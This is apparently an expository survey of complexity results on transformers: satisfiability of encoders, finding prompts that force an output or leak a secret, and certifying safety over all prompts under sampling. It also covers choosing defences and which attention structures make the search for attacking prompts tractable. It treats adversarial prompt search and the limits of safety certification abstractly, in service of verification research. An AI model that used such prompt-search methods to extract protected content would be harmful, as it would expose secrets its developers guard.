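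The obstacle disappears if the position encoding can be any function of the position, since a 40-bit number can then label every tile on this board separately. According to Theorem 5, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard in this case. It is still decidable, because any position encoding with $b$ bits eventually repeats or becomes constant. "Fixed width" means that an encoder's number of bits doesn't grow with the text. The proof still uses encoders with more bits for larger boards, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for models that all use 16 bits.

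### Small models with enormous shortest prompts

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a higher lower bound for a simpler kind of transformer. In this model, each position attends to exactly one other position, the one with the highest score, and ties go to either the leftmost or the rightmost. The model has no position encodings, so information about order comes only from masks, which restrict a position to earlier or later tokens.

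For these unique-hard-attention transformers, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the instance, and it contains all of NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem in less than double exponential time.

The difficulty arises because a small transformer can accept only texts that are extremely long. Their introductory example is a program that accepts texts of this form, where each $a_i$ is one of three letters and only certain letters may follow one another:

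$$0000\,a_1\#\;0001\,a_2\#\;0010\,a_3\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\#$$

At each #, the program attends to the previous # and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111. A text passes all these checks only if it lists all 16 numbers, which takes 96 tokens. With 20 bits instead of four, the program is only moderately larger, but the shortest accepted text has about 23 million tokens.

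In the full proof, the counter restarts from zero whenever it reaches the end. Each pass through the counter is one row of a tiling with $2^N$ columns, where $N$ is the number of bits. To find the tile in the same column of the previous row, the model attends to the most recent # with the same counter value. Such a tiling can describe a Turing machine with $2^N$ memory cells. A 10-bit counter gives 1,024 cells, and a program that counts in binary through every value they can hold takes more than $10^{308}$ steps. Bergsträßer and colleagues use machines like this to construct transformers of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens.

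This construction works with limited precision. Each attention score is just the number of matching bits in two counters, so 8-bit integers are enough for a 100-bit counter. The result also holds when every layer attends only to earlier positions, as in models that generate text.

But the result does depend on how the model breaks ties. The construction needs ties to go to the rightmost candidate, because it repeatedly looks up the most recent #. If every layer attends to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost candidate, the problem drops to NEXPTIME. Tie-breaking also explains why the result is compatible with Theorem 4 of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange. Their encoders have no masks and split the weight equally between ties, so with a repeating position encoding they cannot reliably find the most recent occurrence of a symbol.

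The EXPSPACE-hardness result for unique hard attention does not carry over to ordinary language models, which use fixed-precision softmax attention. This is because unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, and possibly more. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such texts.

### Softmax with unlimited precision

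Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange used hard attention for their undecidability proofs and left open whether softmax would give the same result. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show that it does, even for a much simpler model with two attention layers and no position encodings or masks.

A model with no information about the order of tokens can only use how often each token occurs. The proof uses these counts to encode whole numbers. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such method exists.

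For example, the equation $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 2$. The corresponding prompt is AAABB, followed by an end marker. The first attention layer gives all six positions equal weight, so it computes the token shares, which are 3/6 for A, 2/6 for B and 1/6 for the marker.

To get $x^2$, the model has to multiply the share of A by itself. A ReLU unit keeps the value 1/2 at the positions that contain an A and sets it to 0 elsewhere. The second attention layer averages the result over all six positions, which gives $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \div 6 = 9/36$. In the same way, $y^2$ becomes 4/36 and the constant 1 becomes 1/36. Since $9 - 2 \times 4 - 1 = 0$, the model accepts.

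Any polynomial equation of higher degree can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations by adding extra unknowns, each with its own token. For example, $x^3 = y$ becomes $u = x^2$ and $xu = y$. Two attention layers therefore always suffice. The proof doesn't work with only one layer, because the model then can't multiply two counts. The construction applies directly to softmax attention, since softmax gives equal weights when all scores are equal. Logarithmic precision is again enough.

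Trained models can learn simple conditions of this kind. *The Counting Power of Transformers* reports on softmax encoders trained to decide whether the number of b's is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. They were at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 tokens and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000. Comparing two counts is much simpler than checking the system of equations that encodes an arbitrary program, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces models with an undecidable search problem.

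The construction fails with fixed precision because the model can no longer count arbitrarily far. For example, a model may have to decide whether a text contains more A's than B's. If A leads by one in a text of 1,001 tokens, the average lead per token is 1/1001, which rounds to zero if the smallest positive number the computer can represent is 1/256. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) lists this majority question among the tasks that require precision to grow with the length of the text.

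*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) locates the boundary more exactly. The paper studies how long example texts must be before two programs that agree on them are guaranteed to agree on all longer texts. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language for the counting operations that transformers can perform. No algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, but one can for a fragment that matches fixed-precision transformers, where the length is at most exponential. This makes it possible to decide satisfiability for the fragment, meaning whether a program accepts any text. If a program rejects every text up to the computed length, it agrees with a program that always rejects, so it must reject all longer texts too.

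Deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input is undecidable in general, but some instances can still be solved. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translated C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and ran existing verification tools on them. For each program in their benchmark set, finding it from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. These were small programs, such as a test for balanced brackets, and the existing translations from transformers to C-RASP only work for idealised models.

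### Which results could describe a deployed model

| Length limit | Model and arithmetic | Difficulty | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Hard attention, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| None | Softmax, two layers, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| None | Unique hard attention with masks, fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
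| None | Fixed width, any position encoding | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| None | Fixed width, repeating position encoding, no masks | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Binary | Hard attention | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unary | Hard attention | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unary | Softmax, text-generating | NP-complete | Yu and colleagues |

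A deployed language model uses softmax attention, numbers of fixed width and a maximum prompt length. The undecidability results don't apply to it, because they need prompts of unlimited length and numbers whose width grows with the prompt. The results for fixed-width arithmetic use more realistic numbers, but their high complexity depends on prompts that can be exponentially or even doubly exponentially long, far longer than any model could accept.

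The softmax result with a unary length limit, which requires the prompt to be short enough to write down and check, is the closest match to a deployed model. But in that result the weights are part of the instance and the length limit can grow, whereas a deployed model has one set of weights and a fixed context window.

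## Random decoding and guarantees over all prompts

Most deployed models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can reveal a password on one run and not on the next. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so a developer who wants to rule out such a leak has to account for every prompt. Feng and Stiller prove five theorems about how much harder these two complications make the problem.

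### Model, judge and random tape

In their setting, a model $M$ takes a prompt $p$ of at most $L$ tokens and a tape $r$ of $m$ fair random bits, and returns an output of at most $T$ tokens. All randomness, including that of temperature sampling, comes from the tape, so the prompt and the tape together determine the output. Deterministic decoding is the case $m = 0$.

A second program, the judge $J$, reads the output and returns 1 if it counts as a leak. The leak probability of a prompt is the share of tapes that produce a leak:

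$$q(p) = \Pr_{r}\,[\,J(M(p;r)) = 1\,]$$

This is a target probability for a set of outputs. The judge can accept paraphrases, translations or encoded versions of the protected text if it can recognise them in polynomial time. It checks only the output, so it also counts a password that the user typed into the prompt and the model repeated. Excluding such cases requires restricting which prompts are permitted.

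The instance includes $L$, $T$ and $m$ in unary and the full description of $M$ and $J$, so testing one prompt with one tape takes polynomial time. The certifier can also read every weight, so none of the hardness below comes from secrecy.

### Attack and guarantee without randomness

With deterministic decoding, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete (Theorem 1). The reduction resembles the earlier construction of a small transformer from 3-SAT clauses. The model outputs a fixed secret if the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment and a fixed harmless string otherwise.

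The same model gives Theorem 2, that certification is coNP-complete, because the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the model never leaks. The translation also shows that NP would equal coNP if every safe model had a short, checkable certificate. One could then prove a formula unsatisfiable by translating it into a model and presenting the model's certificate, so unsatisfiability would be in NP. Since every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, NP = coNP would follow.

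Restricted classes of models can be easier, and Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time certification method for one type of attention.

An auditor who can only submit prompts and see the verdicts is in a worse position. Whether or not P equals NP, a deterministic audit that is always correct must try every permitted prompt before it declares the model safe, because even if all but one produce no leak, the last one still could.

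### Counting tapes in a small example

With sampling, one run that leaks still proves that the leak probability is above zero, but not that it is above a limit such as 1%.

Take a model with two-token prompts and two random bits, $r_1$ and $r_2$. A prompt sets $u$ and $v$, with A for true and B for false as before, and a random bit counts as true if it is 1. The model leaks exactly when this formula is true:

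$$(u \lor v) \land (u \lor r_1) \land (u \lor r_2) \land (v \lor r_1) \land (r_1 \lor r_2)$$

There are four tapes for each of the four prompts:

| Prompt | Tape 00 | Tape 01 | Tape 10 | Tape 11 | Leak probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA | safe | leak | leak | leak | 3/4 |
| AB | safe | safe | leak | leak | 1/2 |
| BA | safe | safe | safe | leak | 1/4 |
| BB | safe | safe | safe | safe | 0 |

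Suppose the developer tolerates a leak probability of up to 1/2. Only AA exceeds this limit, since AB's leak probability is exactly 1/2. Tape 11 produces a leak after AA, AB and BA, so a tester who sees only that run can't tell which of the three leak probabilities applies. To prove that AA exceeds the limit by listing tapes, the tester needs three leaking tapes out of four. With 100 random bits, such a proof would need more than $2^{99}$ tapes.

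If the limit is 3/4, the model passes certification even though three of its four prompts can leak. A guarantee that allows some risk can therefore still hold when someone has demonstrated a leak.

### Classes for counting

The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting the witnesses for a yes/no problem in NP. Theorem 3 states that counting the leaking tapes of a given prompt is #P-complete. This is because the tapes can encode the assignments of a 3-SAT formula, so that the number of leaking tapes equals the number of satisfying assignments.

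PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time, is the yes/no counterpart. A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time algorithm that uses random bits accepts with probability above 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes. The majority can be as small as one random tape out of $2^{100}$, so repeating the algorithm a reasonable number of times may not reveal the answer. Deciding whether a given prompt's leak probability exceeds 1/2 is a typical PP problem.

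A superscript stands for an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from the named class in one step. NP$^{\text{PP}}$ is the class of problems that fit the definition of NP if the program checking the witness may call a PP oracle. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) describe it as guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. For plans whose actions have random effects, they show that it is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete to decide whether some fixed sequence of actions reaches a goal with sufficient probability. Choosing a prompt for a sampling model is similar, since the attacker fixes the whole prompt before the model makes any random choices.

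The proof uses E-MAJSAT, a version of satisfiability introduced by Littman and colleagues that has two kinds of variables. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the choice variables makes the formula true for most settings of the chance variables. In the example above, $u$ and $v$ are choice variables, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are chance variables, and AA is the setting that gives a majority. Feng and Stiller turn any such formula into a model in this way, which proves Theorem 4. Deciding whether some prompt exceeds the limit is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete, and certifying that none does is coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete.

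The difficulty depends on what the checker already has, as this table shows for a fixed limit $c$ strictly between 0 and 1:

| Given | Question | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and tape | Does this run leak? | In P |
| Prompt | Can it leak at all? | NP-complete |
| Prompt | Is its leak probability above $c$? | PP-complete |
| Neither | Can any prompt leak? | NP-complete |
| Neither | Is any prompt's leak probability above $c$? | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
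| Neither | Is every prompt's leak probability at most $c$? | coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |

Certifying that a model never leaks is easier than certifying that its risk of leaking is at most 1%. A single leaking run refutes a claim of zero risk, so the first problem is only coNP-complete. Refuting the 1% claim requires showing that more than 1% of the random tapes produce a leak.

The exact value of a positive limit does not affect the hardness, because extra random bits can move the limit. For example, a limit of 1/2 becomes 3/4 if the model tosses one more coin, always leaks on heads, and follows the formula on tails. If the original leak probability is $q$, the new one is $1/2 + q/2$, which exceeds 3/4 exactly when $q$ exceeds 1/2. If heads always gives a safe output instead, the limit moves to 1/4. For other fractions, the proof uses more bits and some rounding.

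The problem's complexity depends on clause length. Feng and Stiller point to a 2021 result by Akmal and Williams, who gave a polynomial-time method for deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. If the limit and the maximum number of literals per clause are both fixed, finding a prompt that breaks the limit is in NP. The proof of Theorem 4 for fixed limits therefore uses clauses of unbounded length. With three literals per clause, the problem is still NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete if the limit is part of the input, where it may be exponentially small.

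### Where the random choice happens

Yu and colleagues also measure probabilities under random decoding, but their prompt existence problem is only NP-complete. In their version, success means producing one exact answer, and each random choice appears as a token of that answer. The answer's probability is therefore a product with one factor per token, and computing it requires no counting.

Feng and Stiller identify a broader case that needs no counting. Suppose the model does all its computing deterministically, writes down a table with the probability of each possible answer, and draws once from the table at the end. A classifier that replies with a single sampled token works like this. The leak probability is the sum of the table entries that the judge counts as leaks, and it takes polynomial time to compute. A prompt whose leak probability exceeds the limit is then a short witness again,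 so certification falls from coNP$^{\text{PP}}$ to coNP. The table has to contain the probabilities the program actually uses, because rounding can turn a softmax probability slightly above 1/2 into exactly 1/2, which changes the answer when the limit is 1/2.

The same holds if a long deterministic text comes before the final draw, or if only a few positions in the text are random. With 10 random positions and two options at each, there are 1,024 possible texts whose probabilities must be added up.

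A short answer alone doesn't guarantee any of this, because a model may sample hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it replies yes or no. The probability of "yes" is then a sum over all the reasoning texts the model might have written, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

Corollary 2 shows that such a sum can be as hard as the general problem, even for one fixed transformer. The model uses nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set share, discards the rest and draws from those it kept. The prompt starts with a fixed description of a logic circuit, followed by bits that the attacker chooses. The model then computes step by step in its own output:

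- At an ordinary step, one token has almost all the probability, so nucleus sampling keeps only that token.
- At a coin toss, two tokens have exactly equal logits and each has slightly less than half the probability. Nucleus sampling keeps both and picks one at random.
- After the last toss, the model reads the recorded tosses, evaluates the circuit on them together with the attacker's bits, and writes either a "leak" token or a "safe" token.

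If the circuit is the formula from the example and the attacker chooses AA, there are four equally likely transcripts, and three of them end in "leak". With $s$ coin tosses there are $2^s$ transcripts. Each one has a probability that is easy to compute, but the judge accepts every transcript that contains the "leak" token, so the leak probability depends on how many there are. Certifying a limit of 1/2 over all the attacker's choices is coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete. The weights and vocabulary stay the same in every instance, and only the circuit and the length limits change. (Feng and Stiller also construct a fixed model without sampling, for which certification is coNP-complete.)

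This model is still idealised because it needs exact ties between logits, and its numbers need more digits for longer texts. Ordinary softmax sampling without the nucleus rule would give every wrong token a small probability, and even tiny errors could change the result of a comparison that depends on one transcript out of $2^{100}$. Feng and Stiller do not claim that trained models behave this way.

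### Bounds for a single prompt

Exact leak probabilities may be too hard to compute, but bounds on them can be enough. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds for one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of partial responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a judge classifies each completed response as safe or a leak. If the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 60% and the leaks 10%, the true leak probability must lie between 10% and 40%, because the remaining 30% could be all safe or all leaks. The lower bound of 10% is already enough to prove that a 5% limit is violated.

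This works well when a few responses account for most of the probability. In the hard instances of Corollary 2, the probability is spread evenly over exponentially many transcripts, so the bounds would tighten very slowly. On five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, Wadhwa and colleagues proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model.

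Plain sampling works especially poorly when harmful responses are rare. If no sampled response is harmful, the lower bound on the harm probability is zero, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is typical for models trained to avoid harmful output. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful responses and still obtains a valid lower bound that is tighter than the one from sampling.

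None of this is a guarantee over all prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their method to many prompts by sampling them from a chosen distribution and checking each one. For every model and task they tested, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe, but even a low share of risky prompts would not rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one.

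### A promised gap around the limit

Part of the hardness of exact limits comes from probabilities extremely close to them. Feng and Stiller give an example in which the prompt is fixed. For a list of whole numbers with an even total $W$, the model tosses a coin for each number to decide whether to include it, and it leaks if the included numbers add up to at least $W/2$.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, five of the eight possible selections have a sum of at least 3, so the leak probability is 5/8. For 1, 1 and 4, four of the eight do, so the probability is exactly 1/2. The probabilities differ because only the first list can be split into two groups with equal sums, 3 and 1 + 2. In general, the leak probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when an equal split exists, and deciding whether one exists is a well-known NP-complete problem. With 100 numbers and only one such split, the probability exceeds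 1/2 by $2^{-100}$, which is too small to detect by sampling or to matter to a developer.

Suppose the instance isn't borderline, meaning that either some prompt has a leak probability above $\tau + g$ or every prompt has one of at most $\tau - g$. Given a prompt that supposedly breaks the limit, the checker runs it $1/g^2$ times with fresh random bits and accepts if the share of leaks is above $\tau$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true mean, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%.

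With a limit of 10% and a gap of 5 percentage points, the checker needs 400 runs and accepts if more than 40 of them leak. With 1,600 runs, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%. The number of random bits per run doesn't affect these figures.

With this promise, the search for a violating prompt belongs to MA (Merlin-Arthur), which is essentially NP with a checker that may use random bits and make rare errors. The promise removes the need for counting, but finding the prompt is still NP-hard because a deterministic model, whose leak probabilities are all 0 or 1, automatically satisfies the promise, and Theorem 1 applies to it. Certification also remains hard, because 400 runs are enough to test only one prompt and there may be $2^n$ prompts.

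The promise needs its own justification, because choosing a limit of 10% doesn't rule out prompts that leak 9.99% or 10.01% of the time. For a leak probability between 5% and 15%, the test above may return either answer. Sampling also requires a gap that isn't too small. If the limit is around $2^{-100}$, a promise that violations leak at least twice as often doesn't help, because a tester would need about $2^{100}$ runs to see a single leak.

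### Choosing a defence

The defence problem of Theorem 5 is to decide whether a developer can stop a model from leaking with a modification $d$ of limited length, such as an instruction placed before every user's prompt. Decoding is deterministic. The modified model must not leak on any prompt, and it must still give prescribed outputs on a list of harmless prompts.

The defence problem is to decide whether there is a defence such that, for every prompt, the output is safe. Problems of this form, with a "there is" followed by a "for all" and then a polynomial-time check, make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$ (Sigma-2). The defence problem is complete for this class, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is harder.

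Neither answer has an obvious short proof. Naming a defence is not enough to prove a yes, because showing that it works means solving the certification problem for the modified model. Proving a no requires showing that every possible defence fails, perhaps each on a different prompt, and 100 free bits give $2^{100}$ defences.

If the developer only chooses from a short list of instructions, the problem drops to coNP. Suppose the list has two instructions, and the model leaks on the prompt BAB under the first and on ABA under the second. Together, those two prompts prove that neither instruction works.

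The hardness in the proof comes entirely from having to choose a defence before knowing which prompt the attacker will use. Keeping the model useful adds no difficulty, because the only harmless prompt is the empty one, and the model gives the right output on it under every defence.

The difficulty of guaranteeing safety on all prompts also depends on what a defence is allowed to do. If the developer can run the judge on every output and replace each leak with a fixed safe reply, the system is safe on all prompts by construction. This requires no search and leaves harmless outputs unchanged. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, which can miss a leak in a form it doesn't recognise. The developer must also control the running system, because, as Wadhwa and colleagues note, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove the filter.

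Certifying a sampling model against an exact positive limit is at least as hard as the defence problem. A 1991 theorem by Seinosuke Toda implies that every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$ can be solved in polynomial time with a PP oracle. Feng and Stiller use it to show that all such problems reduce to certification at any fixed limit between 0 and 1. Choosing a defence for a deterministic model can therefore be reduced to certifying a single sampling model.

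### When the target only has to be the most probable response

Forcing an output could also naturally mean making it more probable than any other complete response, with no minimum probability required.

The toy model from the beginning shows that this is a separate condition. After the prompt ABB, its four possible two-token responses have these probabilities:

| Response | AA | AB | BA | BB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
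| Probability | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prompt ABB forces AA in the sense that AA is the most probable response. It does not force AA under greedy decoding, which has a tie at both steps, picks B each time and outputs BB. It also does not force AA if the required probability is above 0.375.

A target response with probability above 1/2 must be the most probable one, since no other response can match it. Below 1/2, one may have to rule out exponentially many other responses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proved that finding the most probable response to a fixed prompt is NP-hard. The proof uses a model that writes +1 or −1 for each node of a network and then two more tokens. The node tokens are fair coin tosses, so each division of the nodes into two groups is equally likely. The next token is +1 with a probability that rises with the number of links between the groups.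 The last token is almost certain after +1 and a fair coin toss after −1, which halves the probability of every response with −1 in that position. The most probable response therefore gives a division with as many links between the groups as possible, and finding such a division is the max-cut problem.

For a triangle of three nodes, putting two nodes on one side and one on the other separates two of the three links. The +1 then has a probability of about 0.98, and the whole response has a probability of about $0.98/8$, or 0.12. With all three nodes on the same side, −1 is almost certain, and after the final coin toss each response has a probability of about 0.06.

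The proof concerns only the exact maximum. A simple method always finds a division that separates at least half of a network's links, and more than half in the networks used here, because they have an odd number of links. In this model, the response for such a division has at least 98% of the highest probability. For the small transformer built from 3-SAT, however, even a very rough approximation to the best prompt is NP-hard to find.

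Sampling also finds the most probable response if its probability isn't tiny. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* analyses drawing $N$ responses and keeping the most probable one. If the best response has a probability of 1%, 300 draws have at least a 95% chance of including it. This approach fails in the max-cut model with 100 nodes, because no response has a probability above $2^{-100}$.

Under this definition, even checking a proposed prompt can require a search over responses. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists has the same form as the defence problem, since some prompt must make the target at least as probable as every rival response.

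## Model structures that make the search easy, and where that ends

The small transformer built from 3-SAT clauses would be easy to search without its ReLU units. Feng and Stiller prove this for a wider class of attention models. They also show that adding either a second attention head or a second layer that attends to the whole text makes the problem NP-complete again.

### One attention head

An attention head computes a weighted average of values, one for each position in the text. The weight on each value normally depends on both the token at that position and the query, which is the token at the position that receives the average. In the easy case, the query is a fixed token at the end of the text, so the weight and value at each position depend only on that position and its token.

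Suppose the model has only two possible output tokens, the target and a rival, and uses greedy decoding. The target's logit minus the rival's is

$$f = \beta + \frac{S}{W}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights, $S$ is the sum of each weight times its value, and $\beta$ is a constant. The model outputs the target if $f$ is above 0.

The fraction looks like an obstacle, because changing one token changes $W$ and therefore every other token's share of the average. But $W$ is always positive, so one can multiply by it without changing the sign:

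$$\beta + \frac{S}{W} > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S + \beta W > 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum in which each position contributes its weight times (value + $\beta$), regardless of the other tokens, so the searcher can choose the best token at each position separately.

For example, with three free positions and $\beta = -1$, the target wins if the average is above 1. A fixed start token with weight 3 and value 0 contributes $3 \times (0 - 1) = -3$.

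| Position | A: weight, value | A: contribution | B: weight, value | B: contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 4, 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | −3 | 1, −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | 5, 1 | 0 |

The best choices are B, B and A, and the total is $-3 + 2 - 2 + 4 = 1$. This is above 0, so BBA produces the target. (As a check, $S = 11$ and $W = 10$, so $f = 0.1$.) Picking the token with the higher value at each position gives AAA, whose average is only 8/9. At position 1, B is the better token despite its lower value, because it has four times the weight.

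If the best total had been 0 or less, the table would have proved that no prompt works. For a prompt of length $N$, the method requires checking $N \cdot |V|$ contributions instead of $|V|^N$ prompts. To test whether $f$ can exceed another number $t$, one replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - t$, so the method also works for other required target probabilities.

The method still works when rules restrict the prompts, as long as a finite automaton (a program that reads the text once from left to right with a fixed amount of memory) can check those rules. Suppose two B's in a row are forbidden. The search keeps two running totals as it moves through the positions, the best for prompts ending in A and the best for prompts ending in B. After position 1 they are −2 and −1, after position 2 both are −4, and after position 3 they are 0 and −4. Neither final total is above 0, so no permitted prompt produces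 the target.

The argument depends on what happens after the attention layer. It still holds if a normalisation step only divides the result by a positive number and the model adds no constant afterwards. ReLU units can make the problem NP-hard, as the 3-SAT model shows, and so can even a third output token. For example, if the target has a logit of 0 and the other two tokens have logits of $1.9 - o$ and $o - 2.1$, where $o$ is the head's output, the target wins only if $o$ lies between 1.9 and 2.1. If A contributes 3, 5 and 6 at the first, second and third positions respectively, B contributes nothing, and all four positions including the start token have equal weight, then $o$ is the sum of A's contributions divided by 4. The target wins only if that sum is exactly 8, as it is for AAB.

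The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. It is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because for small numbers one can tabulate all the reachable sums.

### Local layers before the head

Real models have many layers, so the vector at each position already depends on other tokens before the last layer averages the vectors. Feng and Stiller's Proposition 5 extends the one-head method to models whose earlier layers attend only to nearby tokens.

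The model has $D$ layers. In each of the first $D - 1$, a position can attend only to itself and the $w - 1$ positions before it. These layers may include feed-forward units and normalisation. The last layer is a single head that sees the whole text, with the same two-token readout as before. Since every local layer extends the view by $w - 1$ positions, a vector that reaches the last layer depends on at most

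$$R = 1 + (D-1)(w-1)$$

tokens. For example, with three layers and a window of three, $R$ is 5.

Each position's contribution now depends on a stretch of $R$ tokens instead of one. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so the searcher can't choose them separately. Instead, the search goes from left to right and keeps the best total for every possible sequence of the last $R - 1$ tokens, just as the example above kept one total for A and one for B. The query at the end also depends on the last few tokens, so the search has to run once for every possible ending. The running time is

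$$|V|^{O(R)} \cdot \text{poly}$$

where "poly" stands for a polynomial in the size of the model, the length of the text and the size of the automaton. For two tokens, $R = 5$ and a text of 1,000 tokens, this comes to roughly a million steps, although there are $2^{1000}$ prompts. If the vocabulary is fixed and $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length, certification takes polynomial time.

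With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible stretches of five tokens, so the polynomial-time result is of little practical use for such a model even at $R = 5$.

### Two heads

With two heads, the logit difference becomes $\beta + S_1/W_1 + S_2/W_2$. Multiplying by both denominators gives the condition

$$\beta W_1 W_2 + S_1 W_2 + S_2 W_1 > 0$$

This contains products of contributions from different positions, so the best token at one position can depend on the tokens at all the others.

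Feng and Stiller prove that this is enough for NP-completeness (Proposition 3). They use the equal-split problem from the coin-toss example, which computer scientists call PARTITION. Each number gets a position in the prompt, where A puts it in the first group and B in the second. Let $\nu$ be the first group's share of the total. An A doubles its number's weight in the first head, and a B doubles it in the second. The only nonzero value is −1, at the start token. With a start-token weight of 1 and $\beta = 4/5$, this gives

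$$f = \frac{4}{5} - \frac{1}{2+\nu} - \frac{1}{3-\nu}$$

which is exactly 0 when $\nu$ is 1/2 and negative otherwise. Lowering the start token's weight very slightly in both heads raises $f$ a little, so that an equal split ends up just above 0 and everything else stays below. For the list 1, 2, 3, which has an equal split, the best prompt reaches about 0.0017. For 1, 1, 4, which has none, the best prompt reaches about −0.0019.

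The gap around 0 is the logit margin, the difference between the target's logit and the highest other logit. It shrinks with the square of the total. With 50-digit numbers, the margin is below $10^{-100}$, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect in such a calculation. The two-head result is therefore a weak guide to real models, because its hardness comes from numbers that real models cannot represent.

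The problem is tractable for any fixed number of heads if the instance comes with a promised margin. Suppose all values lie between −1 and 1, and the promise is that either some prompt reaches $f \geq \gamma$ or every prompt has $f \leq -\gamma$. Feng and Stiller give an algorithm that distinguishes the two cases in time polynomial in the size of the instance and in $1/\gamma$, though the degree of the polynomial may grow with the number of heads. The algorithm rounds the contributions to each $S$ and $W$ to a coarse scale and tracks which combinations of totals are reachable.

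The search also stays easy with any number of heads if the layer ignores the order of tokens. Its output then depends only on how often each token occurs. For a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many combinations of counts, so one can try them all.

### Many heads

The problem becomes hard again, this time with a reasonable margin, when the number of heads can grow. The proof again uses max-cut. Each node of the graph gets a position in the prompt, and the token at that position, A or B, determines which of the two groups the node belongs to.

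Every link gets two heads, which attend almost entirely to the start token and the tokens of the link's two nodes. An A has weight 2 and a B has weight 1. Apart from a common scaling factor, the heads' outputs depend on the two nodes as follows:

| Tokens of the two nodes | First head | Second head | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BB | −0.100 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| AB or BA | −0.075 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
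| AA | −0.060 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

If $z$ is the number of A's, the first head outputs $-0.3/(3+z)$ and the second $0.48/(4+z)$. Their sum is higher by 0.001 exactly when the tokens differ, which neither fraction can detect alone. The total over all heads therefore rises by 0.001 for each link between the groups. For a triangle of three nodes, AAB has two links between the groups and gives 0.062, while AAA has none and gives 0.060. Adding a constant of −0.0615 makes the model output the target exactly when there are at least two such links.

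The scaling factor keeps the total from growing with the network, so the margin shrinks in proportion to the number of links. With 1,000 links it is still about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Feng and Stiller call such a margin inverse-polynomial. Dividing the margin by about 100 takes 100 times as many links here, but only one more digit in every number of a PARTITION instance. The drawback is that 1,000 links require 2,000 heads in one layer.

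### What a second global layer adds

Two layers with one head each can do the same (Proposition 6). In the one-layer model, only the average at the final position affects the output, so each head supplies one fraction. In a two-layer model, the first head computes an average at every position. Each position has its own query and therefore its own weights, so the fractions have different denominators. The second head adds up these fractions at the end of the text, so a single first-layer head applied at 2,000 positions can replace 2,000 heads in the one-layer model.

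In the construction, the node tokens come first, followed by fixed filler tokens that Feng and Stiller call scratch tokens. Each pair of nodes has two scratch tokens, so a triangle has six and a network of $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)$. The searcher chooses only the node tokens. In the first layer, the two scratch positions for a linked pair compute the fractions $-0.3/(3+z)$ and $0.48/(4+z)$ from the tokens of those two nodes. The scratch positions for unlinked pairs output zero. In the second layer, the final position averages over all the scratch positions, and the readout compares the result with a threshold.

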